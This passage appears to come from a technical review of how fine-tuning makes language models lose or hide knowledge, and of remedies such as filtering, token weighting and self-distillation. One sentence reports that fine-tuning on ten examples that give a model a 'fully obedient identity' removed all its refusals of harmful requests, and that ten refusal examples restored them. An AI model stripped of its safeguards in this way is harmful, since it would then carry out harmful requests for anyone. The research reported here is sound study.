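The medical training made short answers too long, but training on short factual answers can have the opposite effect and damage much more than factual recall. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 questions about new facts in either biomedicine or energy and engineering. The target answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and subject.

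| Test | Change in accuracy, points | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| General knowledge, scored by option probabilities (MMLU) | −0.4 | No written reply | No written reply |

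When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and capitalized its first word. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. Much of the apparent loss of reasoning therefore came from replies that no longer followed the expected format.

Among 60 models trained with various methods, those whose replies shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three of the tests. Length is probably only part of the cause, because success fell by 11 points on instructions about length but by at least 55 points on instructions that required a certain structure or content. Replies much longer than the original model's also failed more often. InstructReplay, covered in a later section, aims to prevent this change in behavior.

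### Spurious forgetting

Both studies tested models in formats that differed from the training data, but stored facts can also become hidden when the old and new questions have the same form. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained it to answer questions about those people, then questions about another 20,000 people. Within 150 steps of this second round of question training, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

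To test whether the facts had survived, they took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. One person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so the retraining could not have taught the tested facts. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and describe performance as a sum:

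$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge}$$

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. The sum is an informal description, not a formula for calculating scores. The retraining was also long. It used half of the old questions, which would be about 300,000 if each attribute had one question.

Much less retraining was enough to restore safety behavior in one test. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Retraining it on ten refusals raised the rate to about 99%.

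Zheng and colleagues suggest that weight updates can hide knowledge when they are at right angles to the existing weights. If a layer turns inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$, and an update satisfies $W^\top \Delta W = 0$, then

$$Y^\top \Delta Y = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0$$

The update then adds to the outputs without changing them along their original directions. The researchers prove related results for a stack of linear layers. In the real model, updates after the first 150 steps were nearly at right angles to earlier ones, mainly in the lowest layers. This makes it plausible that the old knowledge survives, but it doesn't explain why the model loses access to the old answers so quickly.

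### How facts can disappear and return

In October 2026, Palit and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation, based on a case where old facts came back without retraining on old data. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace, in half and assigned one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

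Recall of the first group's facts collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Recall of the second group's facts barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups' facts declined slowly, without a collapse.

At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86% of the first group's facts. The answers that outranked it came from the other half.

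The explanation uses the small memory network introduced earlier. Training changes the first weight matrix by $\Delta W$, and the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes by

$$h_a(t) - h_a(0) = \underbrace{\sqrt{\alpha}\,\Delta W \mu}_{\text{common shift}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\Delta W e_a}_{\text{individual change}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the part of the key that all facts share, $e_a$ is the part specific to this fact, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shared part. The common shift makes the new facts' answers more likely for every old fact, but mostly preserves the differences between the old facts. The individual change can alter which old answer the model ranks highest.

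The example below shows how both changes can have the same effect on the answer probability. A person was born in Boston, and the model considers only three cities: Boston and Denver, which are answers from the old half, and Lisbon, which is from the new half.

| | Before | After a common shift | After an individual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Boston | 6 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Logit of Denver | 3 | 3 | 3 |
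| Logit of Lisbon | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Greedy answer | Boston | Lisbon | Denver |
| Probability of Boston | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Probability of Boston if Denver is the only other option | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales every hidden state to a fixed length before the model computes its logits. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length, and the part that identifies each fact shrinks. If $s$ is the size of the common shift, it changes at approximately the rate

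$$\dot{s} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{shared}} - s\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{individual}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state and $\sigma$ is the size of each new fact's individual part. The two $\bar{\gamma}$ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the individual parts favor the correct new answers over the model's current predictions.

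At first, the individual parts favor wrong answers for the new people, so $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{individual}}$ is negative and the shift grows. The shared direction can move probability to the correct half of the answers but can't distinguish between them, so $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{shared}}$ soon falls to nearly zero. Once the model learns the individual new facts, $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{individual}}$ becomes positive. The shift now obscures the new facts as well, so training reverses it, and the model recovers many old facts. Without normalization, the equation reduces to $\dot{s} = \alpha\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{shared}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, so the collapse is permanent.

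Recovery is incomplete because the force that reverses the shift fades as the model's errors on the new facts disappear, and because the final layer keeps some of its bias toward the new answers. Individual changes also accumulate, and nothing reverses them. In the small network, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Training on a few old facts therefore mainly counteracts the common shift, not the erosion from individual changes.

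Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the logits of old facts about the same attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The timing also fitted the explanation. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point always came when the model had learned 36% to 44% of the new facts, although the step at which this happened ranged from 34 to 100. A single test during training could therefore measure the model at its lowest point or well into its recovery.

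### Removing one direction from the weight updates

A pretrained language model may not meet this experiment's conditions, so Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 old facts, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. One set of new facts gave invented people random employers, cities, citizenships and languages. The other named the manufacturers of real products that the model didn't know. None of the new answers shared a first token with an old answer.

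Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%. In 47 of the 54 cases that the model initially got wrong, it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers but gave a higher probability to a continuation that wasn't an answer. Training on factual statements made answers more likely in general and corrected many of these cases. Recall then fell with both sets of new facts, but recovered only with the set about invented people.

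To see how much was hidden, the researchers edited copies of the model. For each weight matrix in the transformer layers, they found the direction that accounted for the largest part of the update $W(t) - W(0)$ and removed it:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = W(t) - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The removed term is a rank-one matrix with strength $\sigma_1$, output direction $u_1$ and input direction $v_1$. It made up only about 15% of a typical update's squared size.

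| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on old facts. The real edit also removed some of what the model had learned, but it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. At 34% accuracy on the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 73% when it had reached the same accuracy.

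Old facts can therefore stay hidden even if continued training never brings them back. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift persists in the product run because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* finds a similar separation for grammar rules. Transformers were pretrained on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

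The two changes depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. With the Adam optimizer, steps in a consistent direction move a weight by a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while random steps move it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{consistent}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

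Suppression of the rules matched the first formula, and the slow loss of internal representations matched the second. A learning rate ten times lower would therefore delay suppression tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold. Palit and colleagues attribute the erosion to errors on the new facts, whereas the explanation given for the slow loss in the grammar experiments is random variation between training batches, which continues after the errors have become small.

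A model pretrained on English and French behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated later. Retraining on French immediately restored the model's French if done before that deterioration, but was much less effective afterward. The result of a retraining test therefore depends on when it is done, although these experiments didn't measure individual facts.

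### Interference and hidden knowledge in the same run

These results are consistent with the evidence for interference, because the common shift is a form of interference, and interference can hide a fact as well as destroy it.

Format changes probably explain less of the loss that Kaplan and colleagues found, because their held-out questions had the same form as the training questions. Chen and colleagues trained on multiple-choice answers with explanations but tested on open questions that required short, exact answers, which made format errors much more likely.

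In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the losses grew when new names resembled old ones, which is good evidence of interference. But greater key overlap can strengthen both the common shift and the individual changes, so the result doesn't show which caused the losses. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the facts may have become harder to recall without being erased.

Both effects can occur in one run. After 400 training steps on the invented people, OLMo's recall of old facts had fallen from 87% to 38%. The edit raised it to 70%, so at least 32 of the 49 percentage points lost were recoverable. The other 17 may reflect erosion, or a part of the shift that the edit did not reverse.

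None of these experiments used random label errors. The theory predicts a strong common shift when thousands of examples repeat one false answer, because the errors are all the same. Wrong answers chosen at random from the full range should cause a weaker common shift, and individual changes should cause more of the damage. If so, consistent false answers would hide more knowledge than they erase. That would fit the earlier finding that models trained on false capitals often still identified the true ones in yes-or-no questions.

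### What a fall in answer probability can establish

If the probability of a correct answer consistently falls further after noisy fine-tuning than in the clean control run across repeated runs, the noise made the model less likely to give that answer, in that wording, after that prompt. This doesn't show that the model has lost the fact.

The experimenter can learn more by splitting the probability into two factors. Let $C$ be a fixed set of plausible answers that includes the correct one:

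$$p(\text{correct}) = P(C) \times p(\text{correct} \mid C)$$

$P(C)$ is the total probability of all the answers in the set $C$, and the other factor is the correct answer's share of that total. In the Boston example, with Boston and Denver as the set, the common shift left the share at 0.95 and the individual change cut it to 0.33. A fall in $P(C)$ alone suggests a new answer format or a common shift, while a fall in the share suggests damage to the particular fact. Retraining might still recover a damaged fact. The share also depends on which answers are in $C$. If $C$ included Lisbon, the common shift would lower the share too, so it helps to compare a set that contains the new training answers with one that doesn't.

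A fact can also keep much of its probability and still be unusable. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts and tracked the log probability of a standard statement of each one. The share of the original gain that remained was

$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{before teaching}}}{\log p_{\text{after teaching}} - \log p_{\text{before teaching}}}$$

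For facts taught through repeated statements, $R$ was still about 0.69 when the model could no longer answer any test question about them correctly. The model gave the newest fact instead in 68.8% of its answers about the forgotten facts.

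## Choosing and weighting the training examples

A team that suspects its fine-tuning data is noisy can change which examples the model trains on, how long it trains, or how much each example counts. Each remedy requires some information about the data or the model and prevents some useful learning.

| Remedy | Information it needs | Useful learning it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove wrong labels | A way to check answers, such as a reference work | Correct examples that the check rejects |
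| Remove unfamiliar facts | Repeated tests of the original model on each fact | The new facts themselves |
| Stop early | Clean test questions about held-out known facts | Whatever the model learns slowly, including most unfamiliar facts |
| Weight annotators by reliability | A record of who wrote each label | Correct labels from unreliable annotators |
| Weight tokens by the model's own predictions | Nothing beyond the training run | Corrections to the model's confident mistakes |

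### Removing wrong labels

*Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that human error rates in real datasets range from a few percent to tens of percent. Its method finds errors by comparing the model's internal representations of the examples, because a mislabeled example often lies closer to examples of its true class than to those of other classes. This suits tasks with a few labels and many examples of each. In a set of factual questions, a town may be the answer to only one question, so the method has no other examples with that answer to compare, and checking it requires an outside source.

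Filters also reject correct examples. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are wrong, and a filter catches 80% of them but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, but the filter removes more correct examples (900) than wrong ones (800). The correct examples it removes are probably more surprising than average, since a surprising true fact looks more like an error than a familiar one does.

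A filter can be more selective when the errors fall into recognizable kinds. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trains models to find names in text, using labels written by language models. It leaves suspected errors out of the loss and treats each kind of error separately. This raised scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points, depending on the dataset. But the method needs a small set of clean labels to measure how common each kind of error is.

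### Removing unfamiliar facts

The experimenter has to test the original model to find unfamiliar facts, for example with SliCK, because these facts are true and checking them against a reference work won't identify them. The filter should also keep facts the model recalls less reliably. Gekhman and colleagues got the best overall accuracy by training on MaybeKnown facts, which the original model answered correctly with only some prompts.

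Long answers are harder to filter because they can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) propose Recall Rewrite. A helper model splits each target answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on factual knowledge. The original model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The helper model then rewrites the target without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

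Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. They compared Recall Rewrite with an older method that removes claims that the model gives a low probability.

| Training targets | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
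| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but also halved the supported ones, and the model refused half the requests. The older method prevented fewer unsupported claims but kept almost all the supported ones.

Removing only some of the unknown claims from the training data may achieve little. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies when all the claims in the training targets were known, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were. The test covered one model and one dataset, and the training answers also differed in how many claims they contained.

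A model can even benefit from training on false claims that it already represents as true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on reference texts with training on a model's own writing, from which a probe has removed claims the model seems to represent as false. In biographies, reference texts supported 54.9% of Mistral-7B's claims after it was trained on such texts and 76.6% after it was trained on its own filtered writing, although that writing contained more errors. For Llama-2 on book and film plots, training on reference texts lowered the share of supported claims from 47.4% to 25.8%. The gains from filtered writing came with shorter answers and more refusals. In the biographies, Mistral went from 63 claims per answer to about 10 and declined 29% of requests. Training a model on what it already believes may also entrench its mistakes.

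None of these long-answer experiments measured the probability a model assigns to held-out known facts. They show that filtering reduces false claims, but not how much of the reduction comes from preserving old knowledge and how much from more cautious answers.

Testing every fact takes a lot of work. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes a less laborious remedy called KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts late in training and leaves the rest of the data unfiltered.

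### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training when performance on a separate set of questions starts to fall. It limits the harm from unfamiliar facts because that harm comes late, once the model has learned them. It is a poor choice when the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach those facts, because training may end before the model learns them.

The decision to stop training should be based on questions about held-out known facts, with clean answers. Training loss is no guide because it keeps falling while the model memorizes errors, and accuracy on the new task can still be rising while old facts fade. Answer probabilities and margins give an earlier warning than accuracy does. One bad reading isn't enough reason to stop, because Palit and colleagues found that recall of old facts can collapse and then partly recover.

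Gekhman and colleagues point out that a single stopping point may not suit a dataset with many tasks, since the best point differs for each task. The benefit of stopping early also depends on the kind of noise. With random label errors, it can prevent a model from memorizing individual mistakes, but the model may already have learned to lower its confidence in every answer. There is less reason to expect early stopping to help with consistent falsehoods, since examples that repeat the same claim reinforce one another.

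### Weighting annotators by reliability

When several people label the same example, a majority vote can remove some errors. With one label per example, there is nothing to vote on. REALM, the method Ghiasvand and colleagues tested on the noisy multiple-choice data described earlier, needs only a record of which annotator wrote each label. It treats the label $\tilde{y}$ that annotator $i$ gives to question $Q$ as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

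$$P(\tilde{y} \mid Q, i) = \beta_i \, P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid Q) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

The reliability $\beta_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it together with the model's weights, so nobody has to say in advance which annotators are good. Differentiating the log of this mixture shows how much each label counts compared with standard training:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\beta_i P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid Q)}{\beta_i P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid Q) + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

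A reliable annotator can still correct the model when the model gives their label a low probability. For example, if the model gives a label a probability of 0.05 on a four-option question, the label has a weight of 0.64 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only 0.02 if it is 0.1.

In the simulated data with 63% wrong labels, standard training lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 50 points on PIQA and 10 on OpenBookQA. With REALM, the model's accuracy on both benchmarks was within two points of its accuracy when trained on clean labels.

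Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM on labels from real crowd workers. With one label per comment, REALM raised a 250-million-parameter model's accuracy at detecting personal attacks on Wikipedia discussion pages from 84.7% to 92.4%. With every available label, the model reached 93.5% using REALM, compared with 84.9% using a majority vote and 91.6% using an older method that estimates each annotator's error pattern before training. REALM had an advantage on these datasets because the researchers had selected the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels. On a dataset labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

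REALM works only with a fixed set of labels, so it can't weight open-ended answers. It also gives each annotator one reliability score for a whole task, even if that person knows some subjects better than others. Its reliability estimates are weakest when questions have only two options. On PIQA, REALM gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a reliability of only 0.28 to 0.44. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested models of up to 780 million parameters, and larger models may resist some label noise on their own.

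### Confident conflicts and token weighting

Token weighting uses the model's own predictions, so it doesn't require a record of the annotators, which many datasets lack. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "confident conflicts", which are target tokens to which the model gives a low probability while its entropy is also low. This means the model strongly favors a different token. For example, it may favor "ball" where the target is "truncated icosahedron". In the paper's training data, many of these target tokens were names, rare technical terms or noise.

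In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues left out of the loss any tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% on both probability and entropy. These are "confident conflicts", where the model strongly expected a different token. Leaving them out nearly eliminated the decline on general benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. But they compared the masked run with standard fine-tuning. A run that masked the same number of random tokens would have shown how much of the benefit came from training on fewer tokens.

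Their full method, published in January 2026, reduces the weight of these tokens without removing them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde{H}_t \log p_t, \qquad \tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

$p_t$ is the probability of the target token, and $H_t^{\text{top-20}}$ is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens. The weight $\tilde{H}_t$ is near 0 when one token has nearly all the probability and 1 when all 20 tokens are equally likely.

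Other methods use only the target's probability. Li and colleagues study losses of the form $f(p)$, where $f$ falls as $p$ rises. The size of the push on the target's logit is

$$W_f(p) = -f'(p)\,p\,(1-p)$$

*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) describes this as a prediction error, $1-p$, multiplied by a gate that depends on the model's confidence. With the standard loss, $-\log p$, the gate is always 1. With the loss $-p$, known as "minus p", the gate is $p$, so the push is $p(1-p)$. A method called DFT gives the same push because it multiplies the standard loss by $p$ but, as *InfoSFT* (2026) explains, treats that weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

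### How much each loss pushes the target

Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the target is one of the unlikely tokens. The entropy is 0.112 nats, which gives a weight of $0.112/\ln 20 = 0.037$. The table compares this confident conflict with a case where the model gives 20 tokens equal probability. It treats the entropy weight as a constant.

| Push on the target's logit | Standard loss | Entropy-weighted loss | Minus p |
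|---|---|---|---|
| Confident conflict, target at 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.037 | 0.0099 |
| 20 equally likely tokens, target at 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

The standard loss pushes the target token almost equally hard in the confident conflict and in the case where the model is unsure. Entropy weighting reduces the push to about a twenty-seventh in the conflict and leaves it unchanged where the model is unsure. Minus p reduces the push to about a hundredth in the conflict, but it also reduces it to about a twentieth where the model is unsure, because an unsure model gives every token a low probability. If the model spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, minus p would push the target by only 0.001, about a tenth of its push in the conflict.

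The relative sizes of the pushes matter most, because an optimizer such as Adam can offset a reduction that applies equally to all tokens. With minus p as the loss, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.25, about five times that of a token with a probability of 0.05. In a mixed dataset, training therefore favors answers to which the model already assigns substantial probability.

Results from Li and colleagues fit this calculation. On mathematics, where a Qwen model already gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81, it scored 36.5% on average with minus p and 22.7% with the standard loss. A loss of this type also preserved accuracy on the noisy OpenBookQA data. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses did about equally well. On puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, where the average probability was about 0.01,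 another Qwen model solved 35.2% with the standard loss and none with minus p.

### What entropy weighting preserves

Diao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 19,000 mathematics solutions and compared the losses. The general average covers a test of following instructions, a test of working out what Chinese pronouns refer to, and MMLU.

| Model | Training | Mathematics average | General average | MMLU |
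|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 68.3 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| | Standard | 69.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| | Entropy-weighted | 69.3 | 80.1 | 76.6 |
| | DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| GLM4-9B | None | 34.5 | 76.6 | 70.2 |
| | Standard | 40.1 | 70.6 | 57.3 |
| | Entropy-weighted | 39.4 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| | DFT | 36.4 | 68.2 | 48.9 |

Entropy weighting prevented most of the general decline in Qwen3-4B and about a third of it in GLM4-9B, with little loss in mathematics. But the Qwen result is weak evidence about factual knowledge, because standard fine-tuning hardly changed that model's MMLU score. Most of its decline came from the Chinese pronoun test, where its score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. GLM4-9B lost almost 13 points on MMLU, and weighting prevented only 3.5 points of that loss.

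Removing tokens completely hurt performance more. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of the target's probability, the average mathematics score fell to 65.6, which was lower than before training, so some low-entropy tokens are evidently useful for training.

These experiments don't test wrong labels, because the researchers had checked that the final answers were correct. For each method, they favored the saved copy of the model with the best average across the benchmarks, so the scores may understate how much a model would lose after a fixed amount of training.

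### When the model is the one that's wrong

A confident conflict may be a correction the model needs. Suppose one model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia, and the target in a training example is "Sydney". Another model gives "Sydney" 0.98, and the target is "Canberra". If the remaining probabilities match, both targets get the same weight of 0.037. The first example is an error in the data and the second corrects an error in the model, but a loss that uses only the entropy and the target's probability can't distinguish them, because both values are the same in the two cases.

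Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts or teaching deliberate counterfactuals, and that it can preserve mistakes the model is confident about. It is most useful when the model's confident answers are usually right. Li and colleagues also warn that a model's predicted probabilities can overstate what it knows.

The protection can also weaken during training. If many examples repeat "Sydney", each small push lowers the model's confidence in "Canberra". By the time each city has a probability of 0.5, the entropy weight has risen from 0.037 to 0.23, and the push toward "Sydney" has tripled. Entropy weighting would therefore slow the learning of a consistent falsehood, but the model could still learn it with enough repetition.

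Entropy weighting offers less protection against unfamiliar facts. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that a low-probability target may be valuable new information when the model is uncertain. In that case, entropy weighting barely reduces the training update, so the model still learns the fact, and learning it can still interfere with other facts. If the model confidently guesses a wrong answer about an unknown person, as Zucchet and colleagues observed, the same weighting makes the true answer harder to learn.

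Outside evidence can settle some of these conflicts. Someone who has verified a correction can train on it with the standard loss and use entropy weighting for the rest of the data.

### Choosing by type of noise

The first step is to find out what kind of noise the data contains. Checking 400 randomly chosen examples against a reliable source estimates an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points. Searching the full dataset for the wrong claims this turns up shows whether they repeat. Testing the original model on the true examples shows how many are unfamiliar. The choice then depends on the result:

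- For random label errors, correct or remove the ones that a reliable source can identify. If the labels come from a fixed set and there is a record of who wrote them, weight the annotators by reliability. Otherwise, stop early, and consider entropy weighting if the original model's confident answers on the subject are usually right.
- For consistent falsehoods, use an outside source to correct or remove every copy. Annotator weighting fails if most annotators share the mistake, and token weighting only slows the learning.
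- For unfamiliar facts that the model doesn't need, remove them but keep the MaybeKnown facts, or stop early if testing every fact costs too much.
- For unfamiliar facts that the model does need, keep them and avoid minus p. The training method then has to limit the damage to other facts.
- For verified corrections to the model's own mistakes, use the standard loss, and check held-out known facts for interference.

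## Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the model

When cleaning or reweighting the data isn't enough, a team can limit how much fine-tuning changes the model by freezing some of the weights, penalising changes in the output probabilities, or training on text the model generated itself. The choice depends first on whether the model needs to learn new facts.

### When the model needs no new facts

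Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on their mixture of known and unfamiliar facts, training different parts of it, such as the attention or feed-forward layers, and freezing the rest. The table shows the share of questions the model then answered correctly.

| Weights trained | Unfamiliar training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
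| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward output matrix only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unfamiliar facts in the data | Not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only its attention weights were trained, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept most of its old ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing helps because the model learns fewer facts, whichever weights stay frozen. The results mostly fit this, but training only the query matrices or only the value matrices of the attention layers taught the model about 0.5% of the new facts and still left held-out accuracy at 90.1%, lower than when only the feed-forward output matrix was trained. Those two runs also had the lowest accuracy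 on known training facts, so the model may have learned the format less well.

The recipe doesn't transfer directly to larger models. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still led to forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single attention matrix. A team that freezes weights should therefore check how many unfamiliar training facts the model has learned. If the number is well above zero, too few weights are frozen.

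Training only the attention weights and freezing the rest should also make it harder for the model to memorise random label errors, since each error is a separate fact to store. It may help less with a pattern shared by many examples, such as a general tendency to give unreliable answers, because the model could still learn a shared format.

### When the model has to learn new facts

Self-distillation trains a model while penalising departure from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, called the teacher. Kaplan and colleagues use the loss

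$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \text{KL}\left(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the second, $z_j$ is the vector of logits at position $j$, $M$ is the set of token positions in the example, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The teacher runs on the same training examples as the model, so the penalty needs no extra data. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.5.

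The teacher was a copy of the model, frozen after one pass of training on known facts alone. Using the original model as the teacher instead gave the lowest held-out accuracy and slowed the learning of new facts, probably because the original hadn't learned the question format and the penalty made it harder to learn. The later in training the copy was taken, the less it protected old facts. A team with noisy data therefore needs a small set of trusted examples of facts the model already knows for the first pass, or the teacher will already have learned some of the noise.

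With self-distillation, the smallest model ended with 90.8% accuracy on held-out known facts, about 2 points below its peak, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused a drop of about 15 points. The self-distilled model still learned 93.4% of the unfamiliar facts. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy ended near 95% with self-distillation, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was larger for MaybeKnown facts, on which these models scored 62% to 65% instead of 45% to 49%. Self-distillation did not improve accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which were tested in the smallest model.

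To see how a model can learn a new answer and still stay close to its teacher, suppose the temperature is 1 and the model fits the training data as well as possible. Its probability for answer $w$ is then

$$p_w = \frac{t_w + \lambda q_w}{1+\lambda}$$

where $t_w$ is the share of training targets that give $w$ and $q_w$ is the teacher's probability for it. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer to which the teacher gave 0.1 ends at 0.55, while ordinary training pushes it toward 1.

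The smaller change also reduces interference. In the earlier example, a new place is in Greece, its key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, and Italy leads Greece by 2 for Milan. If the teacher gives Greece 0.1 and Italy 0.9 for the new place, raising Greece to 0.55 takes a shift of 2.4 between the two logits, and raising it to 0.99 takes 6.8. Milan's logits then shift toward Greece by 1.7 or 4.8, and only the larger shift exceeds Italy's lead and changes the answer for Milan. However, the smaller change leaves the model less confident in the new fact, which could make the fact easier to lose in later training.

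The penalty seems to work by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers. In a test with invented place names, Kaplan and colleagues applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, which held over 90% of the probability. The model lost about 3 points on held-out facts, compared with about 10 in ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the penalty to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

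### Why limits on the weights did less

Older methods restrict the weights instead of the outputs. Weight decay shrinks every weight toward zero. An L2 penalty adds to the loss the squared distance between the current weights and an earlier copy of them. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to important weights more heavily. Kaplan and colleagues tested these methods and LoRA on the same mixture of facts. The table gives the best setting for each.

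| Method | Held-out known facts | Unfamiliar facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty toward an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

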